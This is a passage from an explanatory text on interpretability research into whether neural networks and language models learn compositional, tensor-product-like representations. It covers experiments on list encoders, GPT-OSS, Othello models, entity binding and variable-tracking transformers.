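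The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the good fits either. Neighbor roles give the formula many more parameters than roles from both ends, but they fit worse for every design that copied, reversed or interleaved letters. Neighbor roles do give some different lists the same code, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, but only when the lists have several repeated letters, which is rare in random lists.

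McCoy and colleagues also edited single letters in the networks' encodings. To change the last letter of W X C to D, they subtracted the formula's vector for C in last place from the network's own encoding and added the formula's vector for D in last place. A network that reverses lists should then produce D X W. They made 1,000 such edits to the networks that store a whole list in one vector, and the decoders produced the expected list almost every time. Each edit changes every number in the vector slightly, so it doesn't depend on any one unit standing for the last letter.

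### Are the letters reusable?

A close fit alone doesn't rule out that the network used an unrelated code for every letter in every position. The formula could represent nearly that many separate codes, because it used 20-number vectors for both the 26 letters and the 21 roles.

McCoy and colleagues built such a network to check. They gave its encoder a random vector for each pair of letter and position, froze those vectors, and trained only the decoder. The network learned to copy lists with more than 99% accuracy in all ten runs. DISCOVER fitted it well too, even though the encoder had no representations of letters that could be reused across positions.

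To tell the two kinds of code apart, the researchers withheld certain pairs of letter and position while fitting the formula. They left out every list that had A in first place, B in second, or any other such pair up to F in sixth, along with the matching pairs counted from the right. The networks had met these pairs in their own training, so this tests how they encode letters, not whether they can handle new combinations. If a network uses the same code for A in every position, the formula can learn that code from other positions, learn the code for first place from other letters, and multiply the two. If A in first place has its own code, the formula cannot predict it.

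A correct answer could still be luck. Take the list A M C D Q W, in which A, C and D all occupy withheld positions. Suppose the formula can place M, Q and W and also encodes that A, C and D belong in the three gaps, but not in which order. A random arrangement of those three letters is right one time in 3! = 6. With n withheld pairs the chance is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and about 4% for four. With one pair it is 1, because the remaining letter has only one gap to fill, so lists with a single withheld pair are uninformative. This baseline is deliberately generous, since a formula with no information about the missing pairs might not even produce the right letters.

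In eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, average accuracy was well above this baseline on lists with several withheld pairs. Some combinations stayed near 100% however many pairs were withheld, while others varied a lot between runs. The network with random codes for every pair failed completely and a network built to use tensor products passed, so the test can distinguish between these two kinds of network.

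Some of the good results depended on a penalty that encouraged the formula to use fewer dimensions. With two withheld pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 54% to 97% for the bottleneck transformer that interleaved lists, and from 77% to 98% for the GRU that copied them. The penalty applies only to the formula, so it can't create structure in the network's vectors. It makes the formula less likely to learn each pair separately and miss a pattern that is there.

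The standard transformer trained to interleave was the exception. Its failure is hard to interpret because the formula had scored 100% for the same design and task on B and E, the withheld letters the researchers used to choose the strength of the penalty. The problem may therefore affect only some letters or positions.

### When order doesn't matter

Copying, reversing and interleaving all depend on the order of the letters, so they cannot show whether a network would record positions it didn't need. Sorting the letters alphabetically serves as the comparison because it doesn't require their original order.

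In the digit experiments, the formula with no positions scored 0% on the other tasks but 89% on sorting. Adding positions from both ends raised the sorting score only to 92%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that "RNNs only learn compositional representations when the task requires them".

The later experiments with letters gave a similar but less clear result. Formulas without positions fitted all four designs at least reasonably well, but positions from both ends fitted most of them better. McCoy and colleagues also tried roles based on alphabetical rank, which for Q M Z C are third, second, fourth and first. Rank roles were the best fit for the multi-layer perceptron, at 97.9%, and the standard transformer, at only 87.1%, while neighbor roles were the best fit for the other two designs. So the networks that sorted lists kept some information about the original order, and for some of them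 no scheme gave a very close fit.

The networks may not have used this leftover information, because training does little to remove traces of the original order if they don't harm the output. But the sorting results do show that the networks learned strong positional codes on the other tasks because of the tasks themselves, since training on random lists does not produce such codes automatically.

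Something similar may happen with real sentences. In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula to four networks that encoded English sentences. They then measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the real ones. When the classifier judged the sentiment of reviews or whether two sentences meant the same thing, roles based on position or grammar did not do markedly better than a formula that ignored order. They helped somewhat when it judged whether one sentence followed from another. For a network called SPINN, agreement rose from 58% without positions to 76% with roles from the sentence's grammatical tree.

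McCoy and colleagues suggested that the networks' training tasks didn't depend much on sentence structure. Other researchers had already built a model that ignored word order and still got high accuracy on the inference data used to train two of the four networks. Sentences have structure even when a task doesn't require it, but these networks seem to have learned only a little of it.

### What the list tasks left open

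Copying a list requires a network to record positions, but it doesn't require the network to use the same code for A in every position. The frozen network copied lists almost perfectly without doing so. The conclusion from 2018 doesn't distinguish between these two things. The trained networks also had enough data to learn each pair of letter and position separately, since each letter came first in about 1,900 of the 50,000 training lists. Yet most of them passed the test for reusable letters. On the scale from built-in to unforced structure, reusing letters therefore looks closer to unforced than recording positions, which the task required.

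The designs of the networks weaken this evidence to different degrees. The multi-layer perceptron looks up a vector for each letter, the same one wherever the letter occurs, and places six of these vectors side by side. Each position therefore has its own slot, which is a special case of a tensor product representation. Only linear layers act on this representation before the step that turns negative numbers into zero, so until then the encoding has exactly the form of the fitted formula, whatever the weights are and even before training.

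The standard transformer starts by adding a fixed position vector to each letter's vector. Each of its final vectors needs to identify only one letter, so a sum of letter and position would be enough, and the binding problem never arises. The bottleneck transformer also starts with position vectors but has to combine up to six letters in one vector.

The GRU is the best test of the four because it receives no position vectors and has to fit the whole list into one vector. But it uses the same letter vectors and the same weights at every step, so reusing each letter's code across positions is probably easier for it than learning a new code for each position.

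Separate experiments show that GRUs can solve the same task with different codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs of several sizes to repeat lists of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Even the smallest, with vectors of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the lists correctly.

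The largest networks stored the symbol at each position in its own set of dimensions. The researchers could make a network output another list's symbol at a position by replacing the contents of that position's dimensions with those from the other list. This worked 91% of the time in networks with 512 numbers, every time in those with 1,024, and never in those with 48 or 64.

The small networks gave each symbol its own direction, which stayed the same in every position, and used the length of the symbol's vector to mark its position. In a simplified version, the code for Q M Z is the vector for Q, plus a tenth of the vector for M, plus a hundredth of the vector for Z. The decoder outputs Q because it is the largest part. It then receives Q as its next input and uses it to cancel Q from the vector, which leaves M as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call these codes "onion representations"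 because the decoder peels off one layer at a time. Edits that followed this scheme gave the right output 83% of the time when the vector had 48 numbers and 87% when it had 64.

Csordás and colleagues think the small networks had too few dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make nearly 300 combinations, and a vector of 64 numbers cannot give each its own independent direction. But they also trained equally small networks whose decoders did not receive their own previous output, and these learned separate dimensions for each position, so size wasn't the only cause. In the 2018 experiments with digits, the decoder also had more influence than the encoder on which roles a network learned. How a network has to decode its vector therefore seems to affect how it encodes the list.

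Like reserved dimensions, the onion code fits the tensor product formula, because scaling a symbol's vector is the simplest way to multiply a filler by a role. McCoy and colleagues' GRUs had vectors of 64 numbers, so they might have used either code or a mixture. An onion code fully reuses its symbols, but the decoder has to remove the first two before it can get to the third, so the code works well for reciting a list in order but poorly for looking up a single item.

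### Limits of the method

DISCOVER can only test roles that someone has thought of. None of the six role schemes that McCoy and colleagues tried in 2018 fitted one type of recurrent network, which read and wrote digits in both directions. It might have used other roles or another kind of code. It might also have had no systematic code, since it copied only 83% of lists correctly. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) partly removed this limit with an analysis that learns the roles. Soulos and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into sequences of actions. Edits based on the learned roles changed the network's output as predicted.

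Even a near-perfect fit doesn't identify the simplest set of roles. If a network counted only from the left, the formula with roles from both ends would still fit, because it could give "first of four" and "first of five" the same vector. For the digit networks that copied lists, roles from the left alone reached 87%, so those networks mainly recorded position from the left, with some adjustment for the distance to the end. McCoy and colleagues accepted this limit because they wanted to know whether some tensor product code fits, not which one.

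The experiments covered only finished networks, which is the largest gap for the question of whether structure arises without being forced. They don't show how the structure develops during training or what operations a network uses to produce it. Fitting the formula to the same networks before and during training would show how much of the structure comes from the networks' design and random starting weights, and how much gradient descent adds.

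## Networks trained only to predict the next token

The networks in the list experiments had to record the order of the letters to succeed, but a language model has a looser task. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Subjects, objects and sentences don't appear in this formula. A model could lower its loss by learning grammar, but also by learning which words tend to occur near each other.

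### What a period records

McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER, their method of replacing a network's vectors with a tensor product formula, to seven open language models, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to GPT-OSS-20b (2025). The method needs one vector that holds a whole list or sentence. They chose the vector at the period because a token's vector in these models can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the period's vector is the first that can hold information about the entire sentence.

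They used lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with passives, subordinate clauses or two joined clauses. To check that the period's vector contained the text, they trained separate small transformers, called decoders, to reproduce the text from that vector alone. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoders correctly reproduced all of the simple sentences, typically more than 85% of the lists, and typically more than 50% of the complex sentences.

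The researchers then gave the decoders the formula's vectors instead. For lists, roles counted from both ends did about as well as the real vectors. Roles defined by the preceding word did much worse, although they gave the formula 301 roles instead of 12. For simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy.

Only the complex sentences can show whether a model records grammar or word order, because in the simple ones the subject is always the second word. McCoy and colleagues compared roles based on word order with roles based on each word's place in the sentence's grammatical tree, and word order fitted much better. This surprised them, because earlier work had found a lot of grammatical information in language models. The decoders may have relied on word order because they had to output words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to output a grammatical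 analysis of the sentence, in two different notations, but word order still fitted better.

The code at the period therefore seems closer to a transcript of the sentence than to a thought. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs are chased by cats" describe the same event, but a code based on word order gives "cats" a different role in each. The code does have reusable parts, though. When the researchers fitted the formula without some word-position pairs, it still predicted those pairs far better than chance in all seven models. Edits that replaced one word in the code also succeeded almost as often as the decoders read unedited vectors correctly.

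These results don't show that the language models use the code, because the answers came from decoders that the researchers trained. The vector at a period could encode a transcript that the model never uses.

### Better than the original

On complex sentences, the decoders were more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, even though they were trained only on real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96% on the formula's vectors and 71% on the real ones. This is surprising because an approximation usually loses information.

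McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real vectors follow the formula closely but not exactly. "Spy" as the second word makes roughly the same contribution to every sentence's vector, and the decoder learns to detect that contribution. The contribution varies slightly between sentences, so the decoder sometimes misreads it. The formula cannot reproduce these irregularities, because it builds every vector by adding up standard parts. Its vectors therefore contain a cleaner version of the pattern the decoder relies on, which would make them easier to decode.

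They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully realizing them. In their view, the symbolic description is more than a loose summary, because the decoder came to depend on it, but it is not exact, because the formula removed irregularities. They also suspect that these irregularities may be useful, perhaps because they let a model combine strict rules with fuzzier statistical knowledge.

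Another possible explanation is that the vector at a period mixes a perfectly regular code with other information, such as the text's topic or tone, that may help the model predict what comes next. This mixture could confuse a decoder in the same way, and the formula would remove the other information too. The result is therefore better evidence against the eliminativists, who expect symbolic descriptions to fit loosely, than against those who think networks implement symbols exactly.

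### Replacing a model's vectors while it works

To find out whether a language model uses this kind of structure, McCoy and colleagues took the answers from GPT-OSS itself. OpenAI trained this model to follow instructions and reason as well as to predict text, so it is not a pure next-token predictor, unlike GPT-2-XL. They gave it six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 * 3
- syllogisms, where it had to pick the first listed conclusion that followed from two premises
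- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning a sentence into the passive
- putting a sentence into the present tense
- turning a sentence into a yes/no question

GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

The researchers then replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input, at all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula, leaving only the fixed wording of each prompt unchanged. The model had to produce its answer from these substitutes.

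In the most successful version, each token's vector holds that token and every earlier one. An earlier token's role depends on its own position in the sentence and on the position of the token whose vector holds it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" has a different role in the vector at "poet" than in the vector at "spy". This makes sense because "tall" describes the poet and has little to do with the spy.

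With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Versions in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS does pack several elements into one vector, which is where the binding problem arises. Roles based on each task's own structure also did better than word order, so word order's advantage at periods doesn't extend to the whole model.

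### Moving an adjective

The researchers also edited parts of GPT-OSS's vectors. Suppose the model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To make the economists polite instead, one takes a vector h that holds "polite" and changes its role:

h − W(f_polite ⊗ r_old) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_new)

Here r_old marks an adjective that describes the object and r_new marks one that describes the subject. The researchers made the corresponding change at every layer and token where the formula predicted a difference. GPT-OSS should then answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98% of the time. Edits that moved a relative clause succeeded 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the clause had to change between singular and plural to match its new noun.

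Across all six tasks, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They count the failures as further evidence that the model is only approximately symbolic. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the decoders, because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles.

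Two further checks suggest that the edits change sentence structure and not just word order. In the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. GPT-OSS also never adds position vectors to the residual stream. It uses position only when attention compares queries with keys, so the model must have learned any code for position in the edited vectors.

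GPT-OSS seems to store the identity of a word mostly at the word itself, and to spread information about structure over many tokens. In the editing experiments, changing the vector at a word was usually enough to replace the word that filled a role, but accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers tried to change a word's role in the same way.

In the test for reusable parts, the formula predicted withheld pairs much better than chance on five of the six tasks when an example contained several of them, but not on arithmetic. The successful arithmetic edits don't show that the parts are reusable, because they could also succeed if the network had a separate code for each number in each position. It would need few such codes, since the problems used only 19 numbers in three positions. The failed predictions could also come from noise in the fitting, and McCoy and colleagues don't treat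 them as proof that the codes are separate.

### A board that the network never saw

Structure is easier to look for in board games than in language, where researchers have to guess which roles matter. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, written as sequences of moves such as D3, E3. The network learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly, although its training data didn't include the rules or mention a board.

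In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps opposing pieces in a line, so good predictions depend on which pieces are on which squares. Later work found that linear decoding could recover the board from the network's vectors when each square was labeled as empty, holding a piece of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's piece. With 64 squares and three labels, this takes 192 directions, one for each pair of square and label.

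Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these 192 directions share parts. They treated squares as roles and the three labels, which they call colors, as fillers. Their probe first turns the network's vector h into a grid B, the binding matrix, by a learned linear map. The score for color c on square s is then

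rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is a vector for the square and f_c a vector for the color. This is unbinding, applied with a square and a color at once. The probe needs only 64 square vectors, three color vectors and the linear map.

It was 99% accurate with 52 numbers for each square and two for each color, and it had 57.5% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions. A general-purpose compression of those directions to the same number of parameters was 85% accurate. When the researchers edited the binding matrix to change a piece on the board, the network's predicted moves matched the new board with almost no errors.

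A control experiment by Lee and colleagues greatly weakens this evidence for reusable codes. They built artificial vectors by assigning a random vector to each of the 192 pairs and adding up the 64 that described a board. These vectors had no shared code for a color or a square, yet the same kind of probe read them with 99% accuracy too. The edits don't settle whether the network uses reusable codes either, because edits based on the 192 separate directions worked just as well.

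The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. For the Othello network, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbors among these vectors were squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes. So the network's codes for squares partly reflect the layout of the board. But similar codes for neighboring squares don't show that the network uses the same code for an opponent's piece on every square. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

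They suggest that the single directions other researchers find in networks may be partial views of a richer structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, develop a similar idea mathematically. If a network's vectors follow the tensor product formula, replacing one filler with another adds the same vector, W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r), whatever else is in the sentence. This explains why analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" can work. Linear decoding works because unbinding is a linear map. Zhang and McCoy similarly derive sparse autoencoders, which break vectors into large numbers of features, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Versions of all four tools built from the formula performed about as well as the usual ones. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in models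 designed to produce sentence vectors, but was only guaranteed to explain more than 60% in ordinary language models. The derivations also don't rule out separate codes for each pair of filler and role, since replacing one such code would also add a constant vector.

### Labels that tie words together

If a prompt says that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, a language model has to connect "Bob" with "Thailand" in its activations to say which city Bob lives in. It cannot have stored this connection in its weights, because the connection appears only in the prompt.

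Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching labels, which they call binding IDs. If f is the vector for a word's content, the vectors at the four important words are roughly:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Alice | f(Alice) + first name label |
| France | f(France) + first country label |
| Bob | f(Bob) + second name label |
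| Thailand | f(Thailand) + second country label |

When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second country labels from 500 examples. They added it to the vector at the first country and subtracted it from the vector at the second, which should have made the model, LLaMA-30b, place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the name labels had the same effect. Swapping both kinds of label restored the original pairings, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing.

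The labels also work across subjects. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Labels from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy and labels from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. So a label contains almost no information about the words it connects, as should be the case for a role that any filler can occupy. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested used such labels, and the edits worked better in larger models. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

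These labels are added to the word vectors, not multiplied with them. Addition is enough because each word has its own vector, so Alice's label can't be confused with Bob's. The tensor product formula can also describe such a sum. If one appends a 1 to every filler and role vector, their product contains copies of both original vectors, which W can extract and add. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show that a model multiplies anything.

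### What happens with longer lists

Most of these tests used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 groups of words and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

They separated the three by copying a vector from one prompt into another. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieved its answer, and put it into the original. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

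| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The answer goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism points to the answer before the model has retrieved it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain this by the direction of attention, which lets a word's vector draw only on that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea". If the question is who loves tea, the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name that carries "tea", so an earlier step has to work out which name to look for. The researchers also copied the vector from a second prompt into the original. When the second prompt's answer did not occur in the original, the model did not produce that answer, which shows that the vector held a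 pointer to a word and not yet the word itself.

Position was reliable only near the ends of the list. In the middle of 20 groups, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behavior, and many other answers came from groups close to the right one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured this with a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

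Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around p that is wider for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are learned weights. This formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical. A formula using only position scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability. The researchers found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

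To retrieve a person's favorite food, these models combine imprecise information about position with two more precise signals. The result usually looks like a table lookup in a conventional computer program, but such a program would find Ann's favorite food as reliably in the tenth row as in the first. The models' behavior is close to Smolensky's picture of a network that satisfies many soft constraints at once and appears to follow a hard rule.

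### Did the text force it?

Griffiths and colleagues argue that much of this symbolic ability comes from training on data that symbolic systems produced. The data includes ordinary text and code, and some models are later trained using symbolic programs that check their reasoning. Networks trained on video recorded from a child's point of view, or on about as much language as a child hears, don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks need extensive experience with symbolic systems to become compositional, or could become so in a way closer to how children learn.

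One argument draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. For example, aerodynamics explains what any flying animal has to achieve, and a bird achieves it with feathers and muscles. Grammar may likewise describe the problem of predicting text without describing what happens inside the model. On this view, a model that behaves as if it followed grammar could have learned a procedure that uses no internal symbols.

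So the argument explains why a language model has to keep track of structure, but not why its vectors should have any particular format. The frozen network in the list experiments, for example, copied lists without reusable codes. Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier networks often failed to generalize systematically even after training on perfectly systematic data.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two formats small transformers would learn. The researchers ran five independent random processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers then replaced each combination of five symbols with a single number, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The networks learned to predict the next number without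 ever being given the five symbols it stood for.

To predict well, a network has to track how likely each process is to be in each of its states, given the earlier numbers. It can use a joint code with an entry for every combination of states, which varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. It can also track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all. When the processes are independent, both codes allow equally good predictions, so the data don't favor either one.

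The networks learned the second code. Their vectors came to vary in about ten dimensions, with a separate set of dimensions for each process. The main experiments used vectors of 120 numbers, too short for the full joint code, but networks with vectors of 480 numbers gave similar results. Training also included no penalty on large weights, so such a penalty cannot explain why the networks learned the second code.

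They then changed the data so that tracking the processes separately lost some useful information. The networks still learned the separate code first and only later added dimensions to improve their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward representing the world as separate parts. The output layer may contribute to this bias, because it adds up evidence for each token and then takes exponentials. Exponentials turn sums into products, and the probabilities of independent events also multiply.

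This is the best evidence in these experiments for structure that the data did not force, but it covers only part of a language of thought. The networks kept five things apart, much like a code with reserved slots. The experiment doesn't test whether they would use one code for the same symbol in two different slots. (Shai and colleagues call the joint code a tensor product, but they mean a code for combinations of states, not Smolensky's reusable fillers and roles.)

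It is harder to say that language models learn to reuse codes without being forced to. A model with a separate code for every word in every role would need a huge number of codes, and would see many of the combinations too rarely to learn them well. McCoy and colleagues cite this number as a reason to doubt that language models work that way. Storing whole sentences would be even less practical. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Reusable codes need far less space and far fewer examples, so training on ordinary text favors them even though the loss has no term for them.

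In Othello and simple arithmetic, a list of separate codes would take up much less space. The 192 pairs of square and color would fit easily into the Othello network's vectors of 512 numbers, and the arithmetic problems involved even fewer pairs. The evidence for reuse is also weakest in these two cases, as one would expect if gradient descent learned reusable codes mainly when separate ones took up too much space. But these are only two cases, and neither experiment showed that the codes were separate.

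## A transformer that learns to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to follow variables through short computer programs. Unlike most of the experiments so far, theirs examined the network's vectors at many points during training. A very short program might read:

```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

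The last line is a query for the value of w. The line above it sets w to j, the second line sets j to k, and the first sets k to 2, so the answer is 2, three steps away from w. A variable works like a role and its value like a filler. Any letter can have any value, and the values change from one program to the next, so the network can't store them in its weights.

### The training programs

The actual programs were 17 lines long, with 16 assignments and a query. The variables were lowercase letters and the numbers were single digits. The queried variable was one to four steps from its number, and each distance made up about a quarter of the programs. The other lines contained distractor chains. Some were separate, such as d = 7 followed by e = d, and others branched off the queried variable's chain, such as b = j.

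The transformer had 12 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and 37.8 million parameters. It started from random weights, and its training included no ordinary text or real code. It trained on 450,000 programs, going through the full set 15 times and learning to predict each next character, including the answer. Another 49,000 programs served as the test.

### From guessing to following

For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, little better than picking one of the ten digits at random.

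Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, although it still wasn't following chains. It mostly answered with the number on line 1, or sometimes with the number on line 2 if that line had one. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Because it did better on programs with longer chains, someone who saw only its answers could easily have thought it had mastered the harder cases first.

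In the third phase, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how many steps it took to reach. Wu and colleagues' figures put the start of this phase at step 14,000, after about two passes through the training programs, but their text puts it at step 34,000. Five more runs with different starting weights went through the same three phases.

### Why the first line was a good guess

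The shortcut worked because of how the researchers generated the programs. Line 1 always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to copy. Each later line has a 30% chance of assigning a number and a 70% chance of copying an earlier variable. The researchers chose which variable to copy with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a chain of length two is eight times as likely to grow as a chain of length one.

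Suppose a program begins a = 5, b = a, c = 7. If the next line copies a variable, about nine times in ten it will copy a or b, which both hold the value from line 1. A chain that starts on line 1 therefore tends to keep growing. The same weighting determined the variable queried on the last line, so the answers to longer chains were often on one of the first two lines. The network was slower to learn one-step programs, where the answer could be on any line.

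Wu and colleagues chose this weighting to block a different shortcut. They found that without it, a network could associate the answer with the longest chain and ignore which variable the query named. The weighting makes that shortcut unreliable by producing several long chains in the same program, but it also makes the first lines a better guess for the answer.

### Tracing a number through the network

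To find out how the trained network gets its answers, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from k = 2 to k = 9, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied single vectors from the altered run into the original one. If the answer switched from 2 to 9, the copied vector must have carried the number.

They did this for the residual stream at different tokens and layers. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the number usually moved along the chain. In the program above, attention would copy it from the "2" in k = 2 to the "k" in j = k and then to the "j" in w = j, mostly in the network's seventh to tenth layers. It would then reach the "w" in the query and finally the colon, where the network produces its answer.

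The researchers also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. A few heads did most of the copying, and the network used one of them in both the second and third steps.

In four-step programs, the method couldn't trace the number past the second token in the chain, although the network still answered correctly. The number may have traveled by several routes at once, so that replacing one vector wasn't enough to change the answer. The step-by-step account therefore has less support for the longest chains than for the shorter ones.

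### Names as addresses

A conventional computer stores a variable's value at an address in memory and uses the variable's name to find it. Wu and colleagues argue that the network learns to use its residual stream in much the same way. The vector at the "2" in k = 2 holds both the name k and the number 2. When the network processes the "k" in j = k, attention can search the earlier positions for that name and copy the number stored with it.

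To test this, they identified ten directions in the vectors that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable's name. Replacing only the components along the number directions with those from another program produced the expected answer 92% of the time. Replacing only those along the name directions produced it 87% of the time. As with the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models, the network doesn't need to multiply names by values, because each line has its own vector.

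This separation of names from numbers is more surprising than the network's ability to follow chains, because any network that answers new programs almost perfectly must follow references in some way. But there are only 26 × 10 = 260 pairs of letter and digit, so the network could have given each pair its own direction in a vector of 512 numbers. In another run, the researchers left 10% of the pairs out of training, and the network did about as well as before. Unrelated codes for each pair would not explain this, because training would never have set the codes for the missing pairs. The architecture probably helps the network separate names from numbers, since each letter and digit enters as a separate token with its own vector.

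The network doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables in any one place. Linear decoding at the ends of lines recovered only 31% of the variables' values and the complete table just 9% of the time. More likely, the network stores each variable's value on that variable's own line. The researchers conclude instead that it tracks only the variables it needs. But each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors on the first 16 lines are the same whichever variable is queried on the last line, and they can't reflect which chains are distractors.

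In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Millière argues that transformers do more than implement a classical symbol system, because attention gives them a "fuzzy" form of variable binding. Attention averages over positions, so even a very accurate lookup mixes in a little information from other lines.

### The shortcut that stayed

The network kept part of its shortcut after it learned to follow chains. When the answer is on line 1 and at least two steps away, the early layers copy the number straight to the final colon. From the time the shortcut appeared until the end of training, replacing the vector at the colon just after this copying changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The shortcut for line 2 faded as the general mechanism developed.

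The network built its general solution on top of the cruder one. The number from line 1 probably acts as a default answer, which later layers override when the chain leads elsewhere. In contrast, researchers often describe sudden late improvements like this one as a general solution replacing a cruder one.

Keeping the shortcut made the network less flexible. Wu and colleagues tested it on programs with 2 to 25 lines of assignments instead of the usual 16. It stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, its accuracy dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. It could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, compared with four in its training, but again did worse when the answer was near the top.

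These failures fit the idea that the network learned to follow chains only where it had to. During the second phase, the shortcut already gave the right answer for more than 90% of the programs with answers on line 1, so a better method could reduce the loss on them only a little. These are the programs for which the network never came to rely fully on the general mechanism.

### How hard the data pushed

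Gradient descent found the shortcut first, and the 44% of answers that it got wrong gave training a reason to continue. We can estimate how strong that reason was. Suppose the network gives the shortcut's digit a probability of 56% and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Its average loss on the answer is then

−0.56 ln 0.56 − 0.44 ln(0.44/9) ≈ 1.65

Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and the shortcut lowers that by less than a third. If the shortcut had been right 99% of the time, a network that followed it with 99% confidence would have had a loss of only about 0.08, and learning to follow chains could have reduced the loss very little further.

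The network also had to predict the rest of each program, including which variable a line would copy. Lines were more likely to copy variables in long chains, so tracking chain lengths would have lowered the loss even before the query.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) argues that frequent surface patterns dominate the early gradients, which may be why shortcuts come first. Once attention settles on punctuation, for example, the position that defines a variable gets almost no attention, and training barely adjusts the score that would direct attention there. When Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from symbols such as "=" and ";", a small transformer learned to connect variables sooner.

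Whether a model learns an ability also depends on how often its training data require it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers, some of them given as variables whose values it had to look up. It learned to add two variables reliably only when such sums were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums without variables.

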